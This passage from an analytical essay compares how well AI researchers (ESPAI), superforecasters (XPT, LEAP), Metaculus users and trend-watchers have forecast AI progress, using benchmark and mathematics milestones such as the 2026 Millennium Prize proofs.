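The institute scored answers by their squared error, so someone whose actual probability was 23% would do best to answer 36%. Titotal doubted that many people did this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the format because answers can be scored against the panel's eventual vote, and said that its main findings rested on other evidence as well. Titotal accepted that this one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

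The LEAP episode is weaker evidence than ESPAI's randomised comparisons, because nobody has measured how clearer wording would change the answers. But it does show that even superforecasters and prominent experts can interpret the same question differently.

### How far the contradictions reach

The contradictions imply a minimum error in the dates. If one wording gives 17 years and another gives 34, at least one of them is eight and a half years or more from the figure the evidence best supports, whatever that figure is. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, at least one of their 2023 dates is off by more than 34 years. The published confidence band doesn't include these errors, so quoting 2047 as the experts' date overstates the precision of their answers.

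Surveys that repeat their wording can still show changes of opinion, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high can still show that someone has gained weight. Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved much earlier, FAOL's by 48 years. Even the framing that produced the later HLMI date gave a figure of 34 years, shorter than the previous year's combined figure of 37, so researchers had plainly come to expect faster progress however the question was put. Smaller shifts are less trustworthy. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

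The contradictions also don't show whether the familiar date of 2047 is too early or too late, because the FAOL answers suggest a later date and the answers under the fixed-probabilities framing suggest an earlier one.

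## Who has forecast AI progress more accurately?

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score the dates people give for it. But many of the same people have forecast smaller advances, and some of those have happened.

### ESPAI's smaller milestones

ESPAI respondents also predict when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, such as beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. In 2023 Alexander graded 32 of these forecasts from the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and judges decided whether an AI had done each task.

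The 2016 panel looked unbiased because, by his count, its members dated six tasks too early and six too late. They also correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. The 2022 panel did far worse. AI had done nine of the tasks by early 2023, and respondents had dated all nine too late. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. The 2022 panel also expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI had already beaten professional poker players in 2019.

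Questions about things that had already happened may have confused respondents. But ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, did five more of the tasks. Respondents had predicted that those were also years away, including one they thought was a decade away.

Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later. Grace and colleagues also found that 15 of 18 tasks carried over from 2016 had later forecast dates in the newer rounds. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because the same habit led to accurate dates in 2016 and inaccurate ones in 2022.

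These grades may overcount forecasts that were too early, because ESPAI asks when a task will be feasible, not when somebody will do it. Once an AI has done a task, any later forecast date was too late. But if no AI has done it, the task may still be feasible and nobody may have tried. No AI had done any of the six tasks that the 2016 panel seemingly dated too early, which include Angry Birds and folding laundry, by 2023, so some of those forecasts may not have been wrong. The judging is also inconsistent. Alexander's tables count two tasks, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as achieved when he grades the 2016 panel but not when he grades the 2022 panel.

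Counting only achieved tasks would be unfair in the other direction, because a task forecast for 2050 can only be on that list if it arrived early. Counting all 32 is fairer. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three tasks should have arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. Eight did so within a year of the survey. These errors are not independent, since one new model can complete several tasks at once, but the 2022 panel clearly underestimated the pace of progress.

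### Two milestones in mathematics

Later rounds included a much harder task. Respondents estimated when an AI, given a list of long-unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In 2023 this was one of only six tasks out of 39 that respondents put more than ten years away, and they dated it later than HLMI, which they expected in 2047. In the 2024 round the median date was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

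AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and they solved it in 88 hours (The News International, *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The agents proved that a fluid starting from rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude.

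Claude and OpenAI's agents both had human input, though the agents seem to have had less. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. For the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's staff sorted the agents into groups and gave them several problems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金*. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and had them build on that solution. The staff therefore decided where to direct the effort, but apparently not how the proof should go.

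Read strictly, the milestone's wording may not cover either proof. But it only requires that a laboratory could build such a system within a year, and it is hard to argue that handing a few management decisions to software would take until 2054. A forecast of an even chance by 2054 allows for an earlier arrival, so one result can't refute it, but this is still a very large miss, in the same direction as the 2022 panel's.

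It is less clear whether AI has reached a related milestone, which is to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, including thinking up the theorems. Respondents' date for this was 2066 in the 2016 round and 2037 in the 2022 round. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so it can plainly prove publishable theorems. But people had posed those problems, so the proofs don't show that AI can routinely choose what is worth proving.

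### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

ESPAI's failures would be a reason to prefer practised forecasters if those forecasters had done better. The best test so far is the XPT, whose 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts. They deliberated in four stages over four months (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups.

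Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Measure of AI progress | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
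| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities, and the experts' product would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But better language models contributed to all four. If we count the four as a single result, the experts gave it only two to four times the probability that superforecasters did.

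The experts' lead may also have less to do with understanding AI than it seems. Perhaps people who work on a technology usually expect it to advance quickly, and AI did advance quickly. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on two climate technologies, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was nearly twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high.

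Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

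The XPT also weakens the argument that accuracy on short-range questions shows whose long-range forecasts to trust. Participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions did not hold consistently different views about long-run risks, with correlations all close to zero. Even if one group had clearly done better on the short-range questions, that might not have settled the long-range ones. This result concerns risk, not dates for HLMI. A longer-range test is a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

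### Metaculus's moving dates

Metaculus users have a longer public record on AI. Alexander cites an analysis that compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The margin may be smaller on AI because users know less about it than about other subjects, or because the AI questions were harder.

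The site's forecast for general AI swung widely. One popular question is when an AI will be able to pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass as human in conversation. The forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, before dropping sharply in April 2022. That month Google published a paper on its model PaLM, which mostly confirmed that larger models keep improving.

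Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but a fall of two decades followed by a rise of 15 years means that Metaculus users overreacted at least once. ESPAI's HLMI date, by contrast, hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, despite GPT-3. The researchers seem to react too slowly and the Metaculus users too quickly, and neither record is a good reason to trust a forecast of a particular year.

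### LEAP's early results

In a more recent comparison, from spring 2026, LEAP panellists estimated when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI here means an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

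Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, to which the median member of each group gave 80%. An expert who held both median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of only 40%:

0.8 × 50% = 40%

That expert's unconditional probability reaches 50% in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That year falls between 2050 and 2065, since the median expert gave a conditional probability of 75% by 2065. Quoting 2050 alone therefore makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

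By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts. They also expected AI to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours by 2028, while experts said 2030. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was tasks of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR, which measures this ability by task length, had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

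Other LEAP forecasts were further off. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

LEAP's own question about the Millennium problems also counted AI that only gave substantial help with a solution, so both 2026 proofs seem to qualify. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quartile of experts gave this an 81% chance by 2040 and the bottom quartile 30%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, those answers score about 0.04 and 0.49. This difference among experts is far larger than the usual gap between experts and superforecasters.

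### Todd's ranking

Todd's essay compares forecasts by several groups, including LEAP's panels, with about 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. He suggests readers would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

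He admits his own mistakes. As a LEAP panellist, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% a year before that and 94% by September. He was wrong partly because he expected scores to rise by a constant amount when they were multiplying. A score that starts at 2% and gains two points every six months reaches 10% after two years, whereas one that doubles every six months reaches 32%.

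The ranking is informative but limited. Todd mostly checks whether a central forecast was above or below the outcome. This rewards optimists when progress speeds up, so company leaders could rank well simply because they are always optimistic. Many of his questions, which cover benchmarks and company revenue, also depend on the same few models. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so they did not underestimate everything about it.

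### How trend-watchers have done

If simple extrapolation beat the individuals in the XPT, people who reason from trends might forecast more accurately. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most were early-career AI professionals or others who follow the subject closely, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts.

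| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

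The benchmark forecasts were good, though some forecasters had help because a new OpenAI model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7% while the survey was open. Extrapolation failed for revenue, which grew almost fivefold. Many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple, as it had before.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean for ordinary work. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for a forecaster's timeline.

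The same applies to the best-known forecasts from trends and models. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) credits Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with foreseeing chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then act as agents. The essay's political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Readers also remember the essay because so much of it came true, while they have forgotten many worse forecasts from 2021.

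Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, has also held up fairly well. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it described. In their November 2026 update to the scenario, Lifland and colleagues predict that AI research will be automated in 2027. This is a far riskier prediction than one about a benchmark score, and its outcome should be known soon.

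### Which researchers?

None of these studies directly compares the ordinary AI researchers whom ESPAI surveys with superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. The groups also differ in effort. The XPT's experts had volunteered for months of argument about catastrophe, while Grace and colleagues estimate that a typical respondent needed 16 minutes for the whole ESPAI questionnaire.

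Two forecasts from 2022 allow a nearly direct comparison. ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for university students, by 2027. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which is arguably an easier target, since dozens of teenagers do so every year. The superforecasters could have shared the researchers' view only if they expected nearly all the necessary progress to come between 2025 and 2027. More likely, they expected slower AI progress in mathematics than the researchers did.

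This is only one pair of questions, and the same researchers were badly wrong about essays and poker. A proper test would ask superforecasters ESPAI's questions in the same words and give them the same few minutes to answer.
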